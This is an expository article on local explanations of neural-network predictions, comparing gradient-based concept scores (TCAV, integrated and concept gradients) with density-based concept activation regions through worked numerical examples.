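# Density-based and gradient-based local explanations of neural network predictions

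## Concepts, hidden representations and explanations of a single prediction

A neural network that classifies images takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a number for each class, such as "zebra" or "cow". In between, it computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, few of which have a meaning that a person could name. Explainable AI is the field that tries to give reasons for such outputs. Some of its methods constrain the design of the network so that people can read it directly. Post-hoc methods instead analyse a finished network without changing it. A local explanation covers one output for one input, such as why the network classified a particular photograph as "zebra".

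Concept-based methods explain predictions in human terms such as "stripes", and they include two kinds of local score. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a gradient-based score, which measures how the class output would change if the network's hidden representation of a photograph moved slightly towards stripes. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) proposed a density-based score, which measures whether that representation lies among those of photographs that show stripes.

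### Cutting the network in two

Both scores start from the same move. Pick one hidden layer and treat everything up to it as one function and everything after it as another:

$$f(x) = l(g(x)).$$

The feature extractor g turns the input x into a vector of activations h = g(x), the representation of x at that layer. The head l computes the output from h. When only one class k matters, l_k(h) is the output for that class. Kim and colleagues use the logit, which is the raw score before the network converts its scores to probabilities, while Crabbé and van der Schaar use the probability itself. In an image network, the chosen layer is often a grid with many channels at each position, and h is then all the grid's values joined into a single vector.

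The head receives information about the photograph only through the representation h, so any influence of the stripes on the output must pass through h. This is why people look for explanations there. But the head's output need not depend on all of h.

Every statement about a concept applies to a particular layer, because the same photograph has a different representation at each one. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to detect from the activations throughout the networks they studied, while objects and people became easier to detect only in the later layers.

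### How a person defines a concept

A network has no built-in definition of a concept such as "stripes", so people have to supply one, usually through positive examples that show the concept and negative examples that lack it. For stripes, Kim and colleagues suggest photographs of striped objects as positives and random photographs as negatives, while Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest zebras and cows. The concept need not be one of the network's classes, and the examples need not come from its training data. A few examples can be enough. To study the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine and found that "arms" was more important than the other concepts they tried. Crabbé and van der Schaar used 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept in their main accuracy tests.

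Zebras and cows differ in stripes, but also in build and mane, and a pair of example sets does not specify which difference the person meant. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call this problem entanglement, where a vector labelled "striped" may encode both "striped" and "red". The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones, although people tend to give them less thought. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, describe the choice of negatives as rather arbitrary and show that an adversary can raise or lower class-level concept scores by manipulating the vector computed from the examples.

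With the examples in hand, one runs them through g and trains a small classifier, the probe, to tell the two sets of representations apart. The network itself stays frozen and the probe is no part of it. A linear probe learns a vector w and a number b such that

$$w \cdot h + b > 0$$

for representations of positive examples, and below zero for negative ones. Geometrically it places a flat boundary in the space of the hidden layer. The vector w stands at right angles to that boundary and points towards the positive side, and this is the concept activation vector, or CAV. There are other recipes. The simplest one skips the classifier and subtracts the average representation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones.

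Few probes separate the two sets perfectly, and Nicolson and colleagues put the accuracy of linear probes at typically 80 to 95 per cent. Researchers commonly take high accuracy on new examples as evidence that the layer contains the concept. They disagree about how powerful the probe should be, and *Probing Graph Representations* (2023) describes the dispute. Advocates of linear probes argue that if a simple classifier can pick out a property, the later layers could easily do so too. Their opponents reply that a layer may store a property in a form that no flat boundary captures. In line with the opponents' view, the density-based score does not need a flat boundary. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how close two representations are.

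### Gradients, and adding them up along a path

The gradient of l_k at h is a list of slopes, one for each activation. Each slope gives the rate at which the class output rises as that activation alone increases. Together they predict the effect of a small step of length ε in any direction v:

$$l_k(h + \varepsilon v) \approx l_k(h) + \varepsilon \, \big(v \cdot \nabla l_k(h)\big).$$

If v is a CAV, the product in brackets is the concept sensitivity, the gradient-based score for that concept on that input. The gradient of the whole network f with respect to the pixels gives a slope for each pixel instead.

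A gradient measures a function's slope at a single point, so it can miss the effect of a larger change in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so an explanation based on that gradient assigns x no importance, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

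Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. One walks in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, collects the gradient at every step, and credits feature i with

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the attributions of all features sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over about 20 to 300 points on the path approximates the integral.

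Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight path from baseline to input. A related method, which averages over the possible orders of switching the features on, gives each variable one half. Both divisions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either is somewhat subjective. The attributions also depend on the choice of baseline.

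### Two meanings of "local explanation"

Integrated Gradients and concept scores are both called local explanations, but they provide different information. Integrated Gradients usually produces one number per input feature, which for a photograph can be displayed as a heat map over the pixels. The map shows which parts of the image support the output, but the viewer has to guess what is there. A concept score is a single number for one concept on one input. It names the property but doesn't show where it is in the image.

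An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how much the guessing matters. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a written caption inside each picture, and varied how often the caption was right. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate whether they relied on the picture or the caption. For cabs, they relied on the picture. Fifty people looked at heat maps from two of the networks, made by two methods including Integrated Gradients, and rated how important the picture and the caption were. They reached the right answer 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The experiment tested how people interpret the maps, so it does not show that the maps assigned the wrong values to the pixels.

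One can also make a map for a concept by attributing a concept score, rather than the class output, to the pixels. Such a map shows which pixels make the photograph count as striped, and these may be very different from the pixels that make it count as a zebra.

Scores for one input can also be confused with summaries over a class. The TCAV score is the share of a class's samples whose concept sensitivity is positive. Its density-based counterpart, the TCAR score, is the share of a class's samples that fall in the region of the hidden layer that a kernel classifier assigns to the concept. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for concept-based explanations of language models, therefore classifies TCAV as a global method, one that describes behaviour across a dataset. But both summaries are computed from local scores, one for each sample. A TCAV score of 0.8 for stripes and zebras means that 80% of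 the zebra photographs had a positive sensitivity to stripes. It does not show whether a particular photograph was one of them, or how large its sensitivity was.

### Encoded, used, faithful

Consider a network that decides whether a photograph contains a horse, with a hidden layer of only two activations. The first, h₁, runs from 0 to 1 with how horse-like the foreground shape is. The second, h₂, is 1 if the background is blue and 0 if it is not. The head computes

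$$l(h) = \sigma(6h_1 - 3),$$

where σ is the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Nothing in this formula depends on h₂.

Suppose a person now defines the concept "blue background" with positive and negative example photographs, and half of the photographs in each set contain horses. A probe separates the two sets without error, and the CAV is the direction (0, 1). The layer therefore encodes the concept, in the sense that one can read it from the representation, but the network does not use it, because changing h₂ never changes the output. For a photograph of a horse against a blue sky, h = (1, 1), the two scores differ. Its concept density, the average closeness to positive examples minus the average closeness to negative ones, is high because its representation coincides with those of the positive examples that contain horses. The gradient there is about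 (0.27, 0), so its product with the CAV is zero.

The same formula shows how the gradient can mislead. The output depends only on horse shape, yet it is least sensitive to shape where the prediction is most certain. At h₁ = 0.5 the slope for shape is 1.5, more than five times the slope at h₁ = 1, where the output is already 0.95 and can rise little further.

Real networks do carry information they don't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, and did about as well on networks trained on an equal amount of ordinary text. Much of this information seems to have come from the pretrained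 word vectors the networks started with. In a further comparison on ordinary text, probes reached only 60 to 63 per cent on networks that started with random vectors. The finding still stands, because a layer can inherit a concept as well as learn it. Encoding a property therefore does not show that a network uses it, but a network cannot use a property that is missing from its representation, as *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) points out. A failed linear probe does not establish that a property is missing, because the property may be encoded in a form the probe cannot read.

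In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) give an example with images that is similar to the blue background. They trained a small network to tell horizontal from vertical bars, which were red or green at random. It classified every test image correctly, and its layers encoded colour as well as orientation. The usual significance test for TCAV flagged colour as important in two of the three layers. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but TCAV counts only their signs. The gradient was exactly zero in the two-activation example, but in a trained network it may be a small positive or negative number, and a summary of such values can wrongly mark a concept as important.

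An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the network's output depends on. A plausible explanation, meaning one that people find convincing, may still be unfaithful. Faithfulness has no agreed formal definition, as *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) acknowledges. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) separates two ways of failing, which are missing something that matters and flagging something that does not. "Because the background is blue" is true as a description of the hidden layer, but it fails in the second way as an explanation of why the network answered "horse".

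Whether a density-based score is faithful therefore depends on what it is taken to explain. Crabbé and van der Schaar define a concept as important for an example when the example's representation lies in a cluster of positive examples. By that definition, the blue background is important to the horse prediction. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) uses probe accuracy to test whether the network encodes a concept and concept sensitivity to test whether it uses the concept, though the coloured bars suggest that the second test is less reliable than this assumes. A density score describes where a sample lies, and a gradient score describes how the output responds to a small move from there. The first may still be informative about the second, because training shapes the representation to serve the head, and placing striped animals together can help a network tell zebras from horses.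 The blue background shows that this inference can fail completely. When does a sample's position among concept examples tell us that the output depends on the concept?

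## Gradient-based scores from a concept direction

Concept sensitivity measures the effect of an infinitely small step towards a concept. Kim and colleagues scale the CAV w to length one and define the sensitivity of class k to the concept, for an input x with representation h, as

$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0}\frac{l_k(h+\varepsilon w)-l_k(h)}{\varepsilon} = w\cdot\nabla l_k(h).$$

A small step towards the concept would raise the output for class k if the value is positive and lower it if the value is negative.

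### One photograph, step by step

Suppose a hidden layer has two activations, h₁ for how horse-like the shape is and h₂ for how stripy the surface is. The head computes the zebra logit as l(h) = 4h₁h₂, so stripes raise the logit only when the shape is horse-like. A person defines the concept "stripes" with pictures of striped fabric as positive examples and pictures of assorted animals as negative ones.

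First, one runs these examples through g and trains the probe. Say it returns the weights (−3, 4). The second weight is positive because the fabrics are stripy, and the first is negative because they are not shaped like horses. Dividing by the vector's length, 5, gives the CAV w = (−0.6, 0.8). Next, one runs a photograph of a zebra through g and gets, say, h = (0.9, 0.5). The gradient of the logit is (4h₂, 4h₁), which is (2.0, 3.6) at this point, so

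$$S = -0.6\times 2.0 + 0.8\times 3.6 = 1.68.$$

A step of length 0.01 along w raises the logit by 0.0166, close to the derivative's estimate of 0.0168. The gradient does not depend on the concept, so once it is known, each additional CAV requires only one more inner product.

Sensitivity does not measure how much of the concept a photograph contains. A plain horse at h = (0.9, 0) has a sensitivity of 2.88, higher than the zebra's. Extra stripes would raise the class score equally for both animals, but the step also makes the shape less horse-like, which lowers the score only for the zebra. A striped shirt at h = (0, 1) is as stripy as possible, yet its sensitivity is −2.4.

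### Counting signs over a class

If X_k is the set of test inputs from class k, the TCAV score is

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x\in X_k : S(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

Here are four zebra photographs in the same two-activation network:

| Representation h | Gradient of the zebra logit | S |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5) | (2.0, 3.6) | 1.68 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (3.6, 3.6) | 0.72 |
| (0.7, 0.9) | (3.6, 2.8) | 0.08 |
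| (0.5, 0.9) | (3.6, 2.0) | −0.56 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The third photograph counts as much as the first, although its sensitivity is only about a twentieth as large and a slightly different CAV could make it negative. The fourth is negative only because the person chose fabrics as examples. Along the pure stripe direction (0, 1), all four are positive and the TCAV score is 1.

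Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitudes of the sensitivities instead of their signs. Schnoor and colleagues point out that zero and negative sensitivities both add nothing to the score. A concept that has no effect on the head's output, like the blue background in the horse example, therefore gets a TCAV score of 0, just like a concept that counts against the class on every input. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and test whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5. Schrouff and colleagues note that the accompanying code instead compares the scores with those of CAVs trained on random images.

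### When the head is linear

The gradient in the table varies between photographs because the head multiplies the two activations. In many networks the last step before the logits is a plain weighted sum, l_k(h) = u_k · h + b_k. The gradient of this sum is u_k wherever h lies, so

$$S(x) = w\cdot u_k$$

for every input. A zebra and a teapot get the same sensitivity of the zebra logit to stripes, and the score carries no local information at all. The TCAV score is 1 if the product is positive and 0 otherwise, whichever photographs one tests. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove this and say that it is usually the case at the average-pooling layer of ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, three common families of image networks. An irrelevant concept doesn't get a neutral score there either. Two directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost never exactly perpendicular,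 so the product comes out slightly positive or slightly negative.

At this layer, one inner product replaces a gradient calculation for every photograph, so Aslam and colleagues propose saving computation by using the layer's score in place of those from the few layers before it. Their measure of agreement, one minus the average difference between the TCAV scores of two layers, mostly stays above 0.75 up to four layers back. That may be accurate enough to summarize a class. But if the later layer's score is exactly 1, an agreement of 0.75 means that a quarter of the photographs lack a positive sensitivity at the earlier layer, and the shortcut does not identify them.

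Explaining a probability instead of a logit changes the picture. With two classes and a linear head, the probability is p = σ(u · h + b), and the derivation by Schrouff and colleagues gives

$$S(x) = p(1-p)\,(w\cdot u).$$

The score now varies with the sample, because p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. However, on a given sample this factor is the same for every concept. If stripes score twice as high as hooves on one photograph, they do so on every photograph, and the scores change between photographs only with how certain the network was.

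Three or more classes give the probability more to say. The usual function for turning several logits into probabilities, softmax, leads to

$$S(x) = p_k\Big(w\cdot u_k - \sum_j p_j\, w\cdot u_j\Big),$$

which depends on the rival classes. Let a unit step towards stripes add 2 to the zebra logit, 3 to the tiger logit and nothing to the horse logit. If the network gives a photograph 0.6 for zebra and 0.4 for horse, the sensitivity of the zebra probability is 0.6 × (2 − 1.2) = 0.48. If the remaining 0.4 goes to tiger, it is 0.6 × (2 − 2.4) = −0.24. The sensitivity of the logit is 2 in both cases. Stripes are evidence for a zebra, but in this network they are stronger evidence for a tiger, so it matters which output one chooses to explain.

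Using an earlier layer adds non-linear steps to the head, so even the logit's gradient usually differs between samples. However, an early layer may encode the concept poorly, and a CAV may not mean the same thing in both layers. Nicolson and colleagues report that CAVs can be inconsistent across layers, in the sense that no vector in one layer has the same effect as adding the CAV in the other.

### Saturation, and integrating the sensitivity

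A concept can determine an output and still have a derivative near zero, an effect called saturation. The slope of 0.27 for a clear horse in the horse network was a mild case. With steeper weights, σ(20h₁ − 10) instead of σ(6h₁ − 3), the slope falls to about 0.0009, while the difference in output between no horse and a clear horse grows to almost exactly 1. Schrouff and colleagues note more generally that a high directional derivative may accompany a rise in the output from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.9 to 0.92.

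Their remedy applies Integrated Gradients inside the hidden layer. Integrated conceptual sensitivity takes a baseline representation h′ and computes

$$\text{ICS} = \big(w\cdot(h-h')\big)\int_0^1 w\cdot\nabla l_k\big(h'+\alpha(h-h')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The first factor is the distance from the baseline to the sample along the concept's direction, and the second is the average concept sensitivity between them. For the original horse network, with a baseline that has no horse shape, the first factor is 1 and the average is 0.91, so the score accounts for the whole rise in the output from 0.05 to 0.95. The blue background still scores 0 with any baseline. On the coloured bars, integrated scores were close to 0 for colour and near plus or minus 0.5 for orientation, whereas TCAV had identified colour as important.

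The scores depend heavily on the baseline. One option is the sample itself with some of the concept subtracted, h′ = h − λw. The integral then reduces to l_k(h) − l_k(h − λw), the difference between the outputs with and without that amount of the concept. The user has to choose λ, and Schrouff and colleagues warn that a small value makes every concept look unimportant while a large one makes every direction look relevant. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) also replaces the derivative with a finite change to the representation, on the grounds that a gradient treats the head as if it were linear.

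Another option is the nearest point at which the network is undecided. For a linear head with two classes, the score then has a closed form,

$$\text{ICS} = \cos^2\theta\,(p-0.5),$$

where θ is the angle between the CAV and the head's weight vector. Because of the square, turning the CAV round to point away from stripes leaves the score unchanged, so its sign shows which class the network favoured and not whether the concept favours that class. The square also shrinks the score when the CAV is inaccurate. At a cosine of 0.1, the score cannot exceed 0.005. Schrouff and colleagues did see values below 0.1 per cent in larger networks with few concept pictures, and they improved the results for most layers by adding flipped and recoloured copies of the pictures. Integrated sensitivity also lacks the completeness of Integrated Gradients, so the scores of several concepts need not add up to the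 change in output.

To test whether such scores help people, the same team asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network had labelled each of 40 images "zebra". They were right 69 per cent of the time without explanations, 65 per cent with class-level scores, and 82 per cent with both class-level and local scores. I would not attribute the whole gain to participants understanding how the network used stripes.

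Integrated scores rise and fall with the predicted probability, so a row of zeros strongly suggests that the network did not predict "zebra", even if the reader ignores which concepts the scores belong to.

### Which way the concept points

All these scores depend on the CAV, and integration cannot correct a CAV that points in the wrong direction. A linear classifier's normal vector can point in a different direction from the difference between the two groups' averages, because separating two groups is a different task from describing how they differ.

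Suppose a concept raises h₁ by 1 and leaves h₂ unchanged, in a layer where the brightness of the photograph shifts both activations up or down by the same large amount. The difference between the group means is (1, 0), which is the concept's true effect. But h₁ alone doesn't reliably show whether the concept is present, because brightness changes it much more than the concept does. Subtracting h₂ cancels the effect of brightness, so a good linear probe has a normal close to (0.71, −0.71). If the output is h₂, adding the concept does not change it. The difference of means correctly gives a sensitivity of 0, but the probe's normal incorrectly gives −0.71.

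*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer et al., 2022) recommends the difference of means for this reason. Its version, PatternCAV, predicts the activations from the concept label, the reverse of an ordinary probe. With yes-or-no labels, this gives exactly the difference of means.

To test the estimated directions against known ones, they used images in which they could add or remove a concept: a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and body parts of synthetic birds. The difference between an image's representations with and without the concept served as its true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image network, the difference of means was closer to the true directions than the normal of a support vector machine, the usual linear probe, although the support vector machine separated the groups better. This test somewhat favours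 the difference of means, since the average of the true directions is also a difference between two means.

Their test of TCAV doesn't have that problem. Each of ten classes of synthetic bird had one defining body part, and all other parts were random, so a network had to use the defining part. That part's TCAV score should therefore be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while classifier normals gave scores closer to 0.5. In ResNet18, every kind of CAV got a perfect result, possibly because the head is linear. If only average pooling and a weighted sum follow the chosen layer, every TCAV score is 0 or 1 whatever the direction, so a perfect result is no evidence that the CAVs are good.

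Pahde and colleagues also retrained networks with a penalty on the squared concept sensitivity, to stop them from using the timestamp. In VGG16, the share of relevance that a heat-map method assigned to the timestamp fell from 62 to 26 per cent when the concept direction was the difference of means, but only to 54–60 per cent when it was a classifier normal. In ResNet18, the share hardly changed with any of the directions.

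The difference of means removes variation unrelated to the concept, such as the brightness in the example, but keeps properties that differ between the two sets on average. If the positive examples are zebras and the negative ones are cows, the difference still includes the mane. Pahde and colleagues themselves think that a classifier may be the better choice for detecting whether a sample shows a concept.

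### Concept Gradients

A CAV gives a concept the same direction everywhere in the layer, which fails if no flat boundary separates the examples. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, drop this assumption but keep the derivative. They replace the linear probe with a differentiable function q that estimates the concept from the representation and may be curved. In practice, they fine-tune a copy of the network to predict the concept. The gradient of q at h then gives a direction for that particular sample, and the score for a single concept is

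$$\text{CG}(x) = \frac{\nabla q(h)\cdot\nabla l_k(h)}{\|\nabla q(h)\|^2}.$$

The formula comes from the chain rule. With a single activation, the change in output per unit of concept is the slope of the output divided by the slope of the concept. With many activations, many different small moves change the concept q by the same amount, because any of them can be combined with a move that leaves q unchanged. Bai and colleagues choose the shortest, which runs along the gradient of q. Dividing that gradient by its squared length gives a step that changes q by one unit to first order. The predicted change in output is the inner product of this step with the gradient of l_k.

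If q is linear, the score has the same sign as concept sensitivity and differs only in scale. Bai and colleagues object that concept sensitivity is not the exact chain-rule derivative, so it depends on how the layer scales its activations. In their example, the output is y = 0.1x₀ + x₁ and the concepts are x₀ and x₁, so the second affects the output ten times as much. A hidden layer stores h₀ = x₀/100 and h₁ = x₁, so y = 10h₀ + h₁. Concept sensitivity gives 10 for the first concept and 1 for the second, the reverse of the true order, while the concept gradient gives 0.1 and 1. Swapping the concept and the output also leaves the inner product of their gradients unchanged, so, like a correlation, it measures how much the two rise together rather than how much one changes per unit of the other.

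This correction made little difference on real data. Bai and colleagues used bird photographs labelled for 112 attributes, such as bill shape. For each photograph, they ranked the attributes by score and measured the share of the bird's actual attributes that came in the top 30. This share was 98.22 per cent with the full formula and 98.18 per cent with the plain inner product. The curved concept function seems to have mattered much more, since TCAV's best results on three networks ranged from 61 to 73 per cent.

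Scoring all the attributes jointly, with the other concepts held fixed for each score, reduced the figure to 31 per cent. A small example shows how this can happen. Let y = x₀ + x₁, with concepts c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. In terms of the concepts, y = −9c₀ + 10c₁. The first concept gets a negative score, even though raising x₀ alone raises y, because holding c₁ fixed while raising x₀ forces x₁ down by ten times as much.

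The clearest evidence for the method comes from a synthetic task in which Bai and colleagues knew the true derivative of the output with respect to each concept. The concept gradient had a mean squared error of 0.0036, compared with 0.035 for CAV at the best of three layers. The bird test is harder to interpret because its labels record the attributes a bird has, not the ones the network uses. If a network ignored bill shape, a faithful score for bill shape would be near zero on every bird, and the test would count that as a mistake.

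## Density-based scores from a concept region

Bai and colleagues replaced the flat boundary of a CAV with a curved function, but they still explained a prediction with a derivative of the output. Crabbé and van der Schaar's score, the concept density, uses neither a boundary nor a derivative. It depends only on the feature extractor g and the example inputs, not on the head l.

### Four animals and a flat boundary

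One argument against CAVs concerns the last hidden layer of a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The head computes each logit as a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so the boundary between any two classes is flat. To classify well, the network has to arrange the activations for the four animals so that flat boundaries can separate them. Training doesn't require the same separation between striped and unstriped animals, because the network never receives a label for stripes.

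The problem can occur with only two activations, h₁ and h₂. Suppose the animals form tight clusters at the corners of a square, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (−1, 1) and cows at (1, −1). A head with the logits h₁ + h₂ for tiger, −h₁ − h₂ for zebra, −h₁ + h₂ for lion and h₁ − h₂ for cow classifies every animal correctly. A linear probe for stripes must satisfy w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 at the tigers and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0 at the zebras, and adding the two gives b > 0. The same argument for the lions and cows gives b < 0, so no linear probe can classify all four clusters correctly. If the clusters are equally large, the best probe gets three of them right, for an accuracy of 75 per cent. The difference of means is then the zero vector, which has no direction, because the striped and unstriped animals both have their mean at (0, 0).

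*FastCAV* (2025), which offers a faster way to compute CAVs, treats a poor linear probe as a sign that the network has not learned the concept well enough. That inference would be wrong in the square, because striped and plain animals never share a cluster.

How often this happens depends on the number of activations. With two activations, a flat boundary can produce 14 of the 16 ways to label four clusters as striped or plain. With three, it can produce all 16, unless the clusters lie in one plane. The objection is therefore strongest for a layer with few activations and many clusters.

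### The smoothness assumption

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the assumption of linear separability with one they call concept smoothness. They adapt it from semi-supervised learning, in which an algorithm extends a few known labels to nearby unlabelled points. A layer encodes a concept if one can divide the layer's space into two parts, with positive examples greatly outnumbering negative ones in the first, called the concept activation region (CAR), and the reverse in the second. Two representations that lie close together in a densely populated area must also fall in the same part.

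Linear separability is the special case in which a flat boundary divides the parts. The four animals also satisfy the assumption, with one piece of the region around the tigers and another around the zebras. The definition sets no threshold for "greatly outnumber", "close" or "densely populated", so applying it requires a measure of closeness and a classifier to draw the boundary.

### From closeness to a density

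The measure of closeness is a kernel κ, and the one they use most is the Gaussian kernel,

$$\kappa(h,h') = \exp\!\big(-(\gamma\,\|h-h'\|)^2\big),$$

where ‖h − h′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two representations. The kernel equals 1 when they coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart. The kernel width γ sets how fast it falls. Despite the name, a larger γ makes the kernel narrower: at a distance of 1, closeness is 0.78 for γ = 0.5, 0.37 for γ = 1 and 0.02 for γ = 2. Because only distances matter, rotating the axes of the layer changes nothing.

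With N positive examples, whose representations are h⁺₁ to h⁺_N, and N negative ones, the concept density is

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa(h,h^+_n) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa(h,h^-_n).$$

The first term is the average closeness to the positive examples, and the second is the average closeness to the negative ones. With a Gaussian kernel, the result lies between −1 and 1. It is positive where the positive examples are denser than the negative ones, and negative where they are less dense.

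This illustration uses one example from each corner of the square, with the tiger and the zebra as positives and the lion and the cow as negatives. The positions are invented, and the densities below are calculated from the formula with γ = 1.

| Representation h | Closeness to positives | Closeness to negatives | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.018 | 0.482 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.309 | 0.082 | 0.227 |
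| (0, 0) | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |

In the first row, the photograph coincides with the tiger, which contributes a closeness of 1. The zebra, at a squared distance of 8, contributes only 0.0003, so the two average 0.500. The lion and the cow each have a squared distance of 4 and a closeness of 0.018. At the lion's corner, the density is −0.482 by symmetry.

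The last two rows both have a density of zero or nearly zero, but for different reasons. The photograph at the origin is equally close to all four animals, so the evidence for and against stripes cancels out. The one at (4, 4) resembles none of the examples, so there is hardly any evidence either way. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out both possibilities, but the score alone cannot distinguish them. Someone who sees "0" might conclude that the photograph has no stripes, although neither case supports that. Reporting the two averages alongside their difference would remove the ambiguity without extra computation.

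Even a perfect tiger scores only 0.482, because half of the positive examples are zebras, which are not close to a tiger. If the positives form ten equally large clusters that lie far apart, the density at the centre of a cluster can hardly exceed 0.1. If only 10 of 200 positive examples show striped shirts, a photograph of a striped shirt that resembles nothing else in the set can score at most 0.05. The density therefore depends partly on how varied the person's chosen examples are, so comparing the densities of "stripes" and "hooves" on the same photograph does not show which concept is more strongly present.

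### Choosing the kernel width

The density also depends on the kernel width. At (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.227 with γ = 1 but only 0.068 with γ = 0.5 or γ = 2. The wider kernel makes the negatives seem almost as close as the positives (0.54 against 0.60), while the narrower one makes even the tiger seem far away.

Distances in a real layer can also be much larger than in the square. If two representations typically lie 20 apart, γ = 1 gives a closeness of e⁻⁴⁰⁰, and the density of every new sample is practically zero. A suitable γ would be closer to 0.05.

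Crabbé and van der Schaar choose γ with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, using 1,000 trials. They look for the width at which the sign of the density best separates positive from negative examples. This is a sensible way to avoid a useless kernel, but it ignores the size of the density. In the square, every width gives all four corners the right sign, so the criterion does not favor either γ = 0.5 or γ = 1, although the density at (0.5, 0.5) differs more than threefold between them.

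Testing the kernel width on the same examples that define the density also risks choosing a kernel that is too narrow, because each example counts as its own closest neighbour. A sufficiently narrow kernel then gives every example the right sign and almost every other point a density of zero. Testing each width on held-out examples avoids this. Crabbé and van der Schaar use held-out examples to tune the classifier that defines the region, but they do not mention using them for the density.

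### Drawing the region

One obvious way to draw the region is to include every point where the density is positive. This rule is a Parzen window classifier. For the four animals, the density has the same sign as the product h₁h₂, so the region consists of the upper right and lower left quarters of the plane.

The drawback is cost. Classifying one new photograph requires its closeness to every positive and negative example, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the sets. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore fit a support vector classifier, which places a sample in the region if

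$$\sum_n \alpha_n\,\kappa(h,h^+_n) - \sum_n \alpha'_n\,\kappa(h,h^-_n) + \beta > 0.$$

The Parzen classifier gives every example the same weight and has no constant β. The support vector classifier learns the weights and the constant from the examples, and many of the weights can be zero. Only the examples with non-zero weights, called support vectors, affect the result for a new photograph.

The classifier outputs only yes or no, so its output is constant except for a jump at the boundary, and its derivative can't be used to attribute the concept to individual pixels. As a compromise, Crabbé and van der Schaar first tried a density built from the support vectors alone, but the attributions often vanished. They suspect that the Gaussian kernel's rapid decay was the cause. Support vectors tend to lie near the boundary, so a typical zebra in the middle of its cluster may be far from all of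 them, and both the sparse density and its gradient are then almost zero. The full density uses all the examples, so a sample is more likely to have at least one nearby. They accept the extra computation, limit each set to 250 examples and store the examples' representations to avoid recomputing them.

The region and the density can therefore disagree about the same photograph. For example, a photograph can have a slightly positive density and still fall outside the region. The classifier uses its software library's default settings, whereas the density uses a tuned width. The code that Crabbé published with the paper fits the classifier first, then tunes the width separately. The learned weights and constant also shift the region's boundary.

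The region also handles isolated samples poorly. Far from all the examples, every kernel value is close to zero and only β remains, so the classifier gives all such samples the same answer. In the square, symmetry makes β zero, so a density of 0.000000008 is enough for the point at (4, 4) to count as striped. A reader who saw that density could tell that something was unusual, but membership of the region doesn't reveal it.

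### What a linear kernel does

The simplest kernel is the inner product, κ(h, h′) = h · h′. If m⁺ and m⁻ are the average representations of the positive and negative examples, the density becomes

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n h\cdot h^+_n - \frac{1}{N}\sum_n h\cdot h^-_n = h\cdot(m^+ - m^-).$$

With a linear kernel, the density is the projection of the sample on the difference of means, m⁺ − m⁻, the direction that Pahde and colleagues recommend as a CAV. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that the gradient of any concept density can serve as a local CAV, with a different direction for each sample, and that a linear kernel makes this gradient the same everywhere, equal to m⁺ − m⁻. For the four animals, the difference of means is zero, so the linear density of every photograph is also zero.

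A linear kernel conflicts with the paper's own definition, which requires a kernel to be non-negative. The tiger at (1, 1) and the zebra at (−1, −1) have an inner product of −2. The inner product also doesn't measure closeness. The tiger's inner product is 2 with itself but 6 with a distant point at (3, 3).

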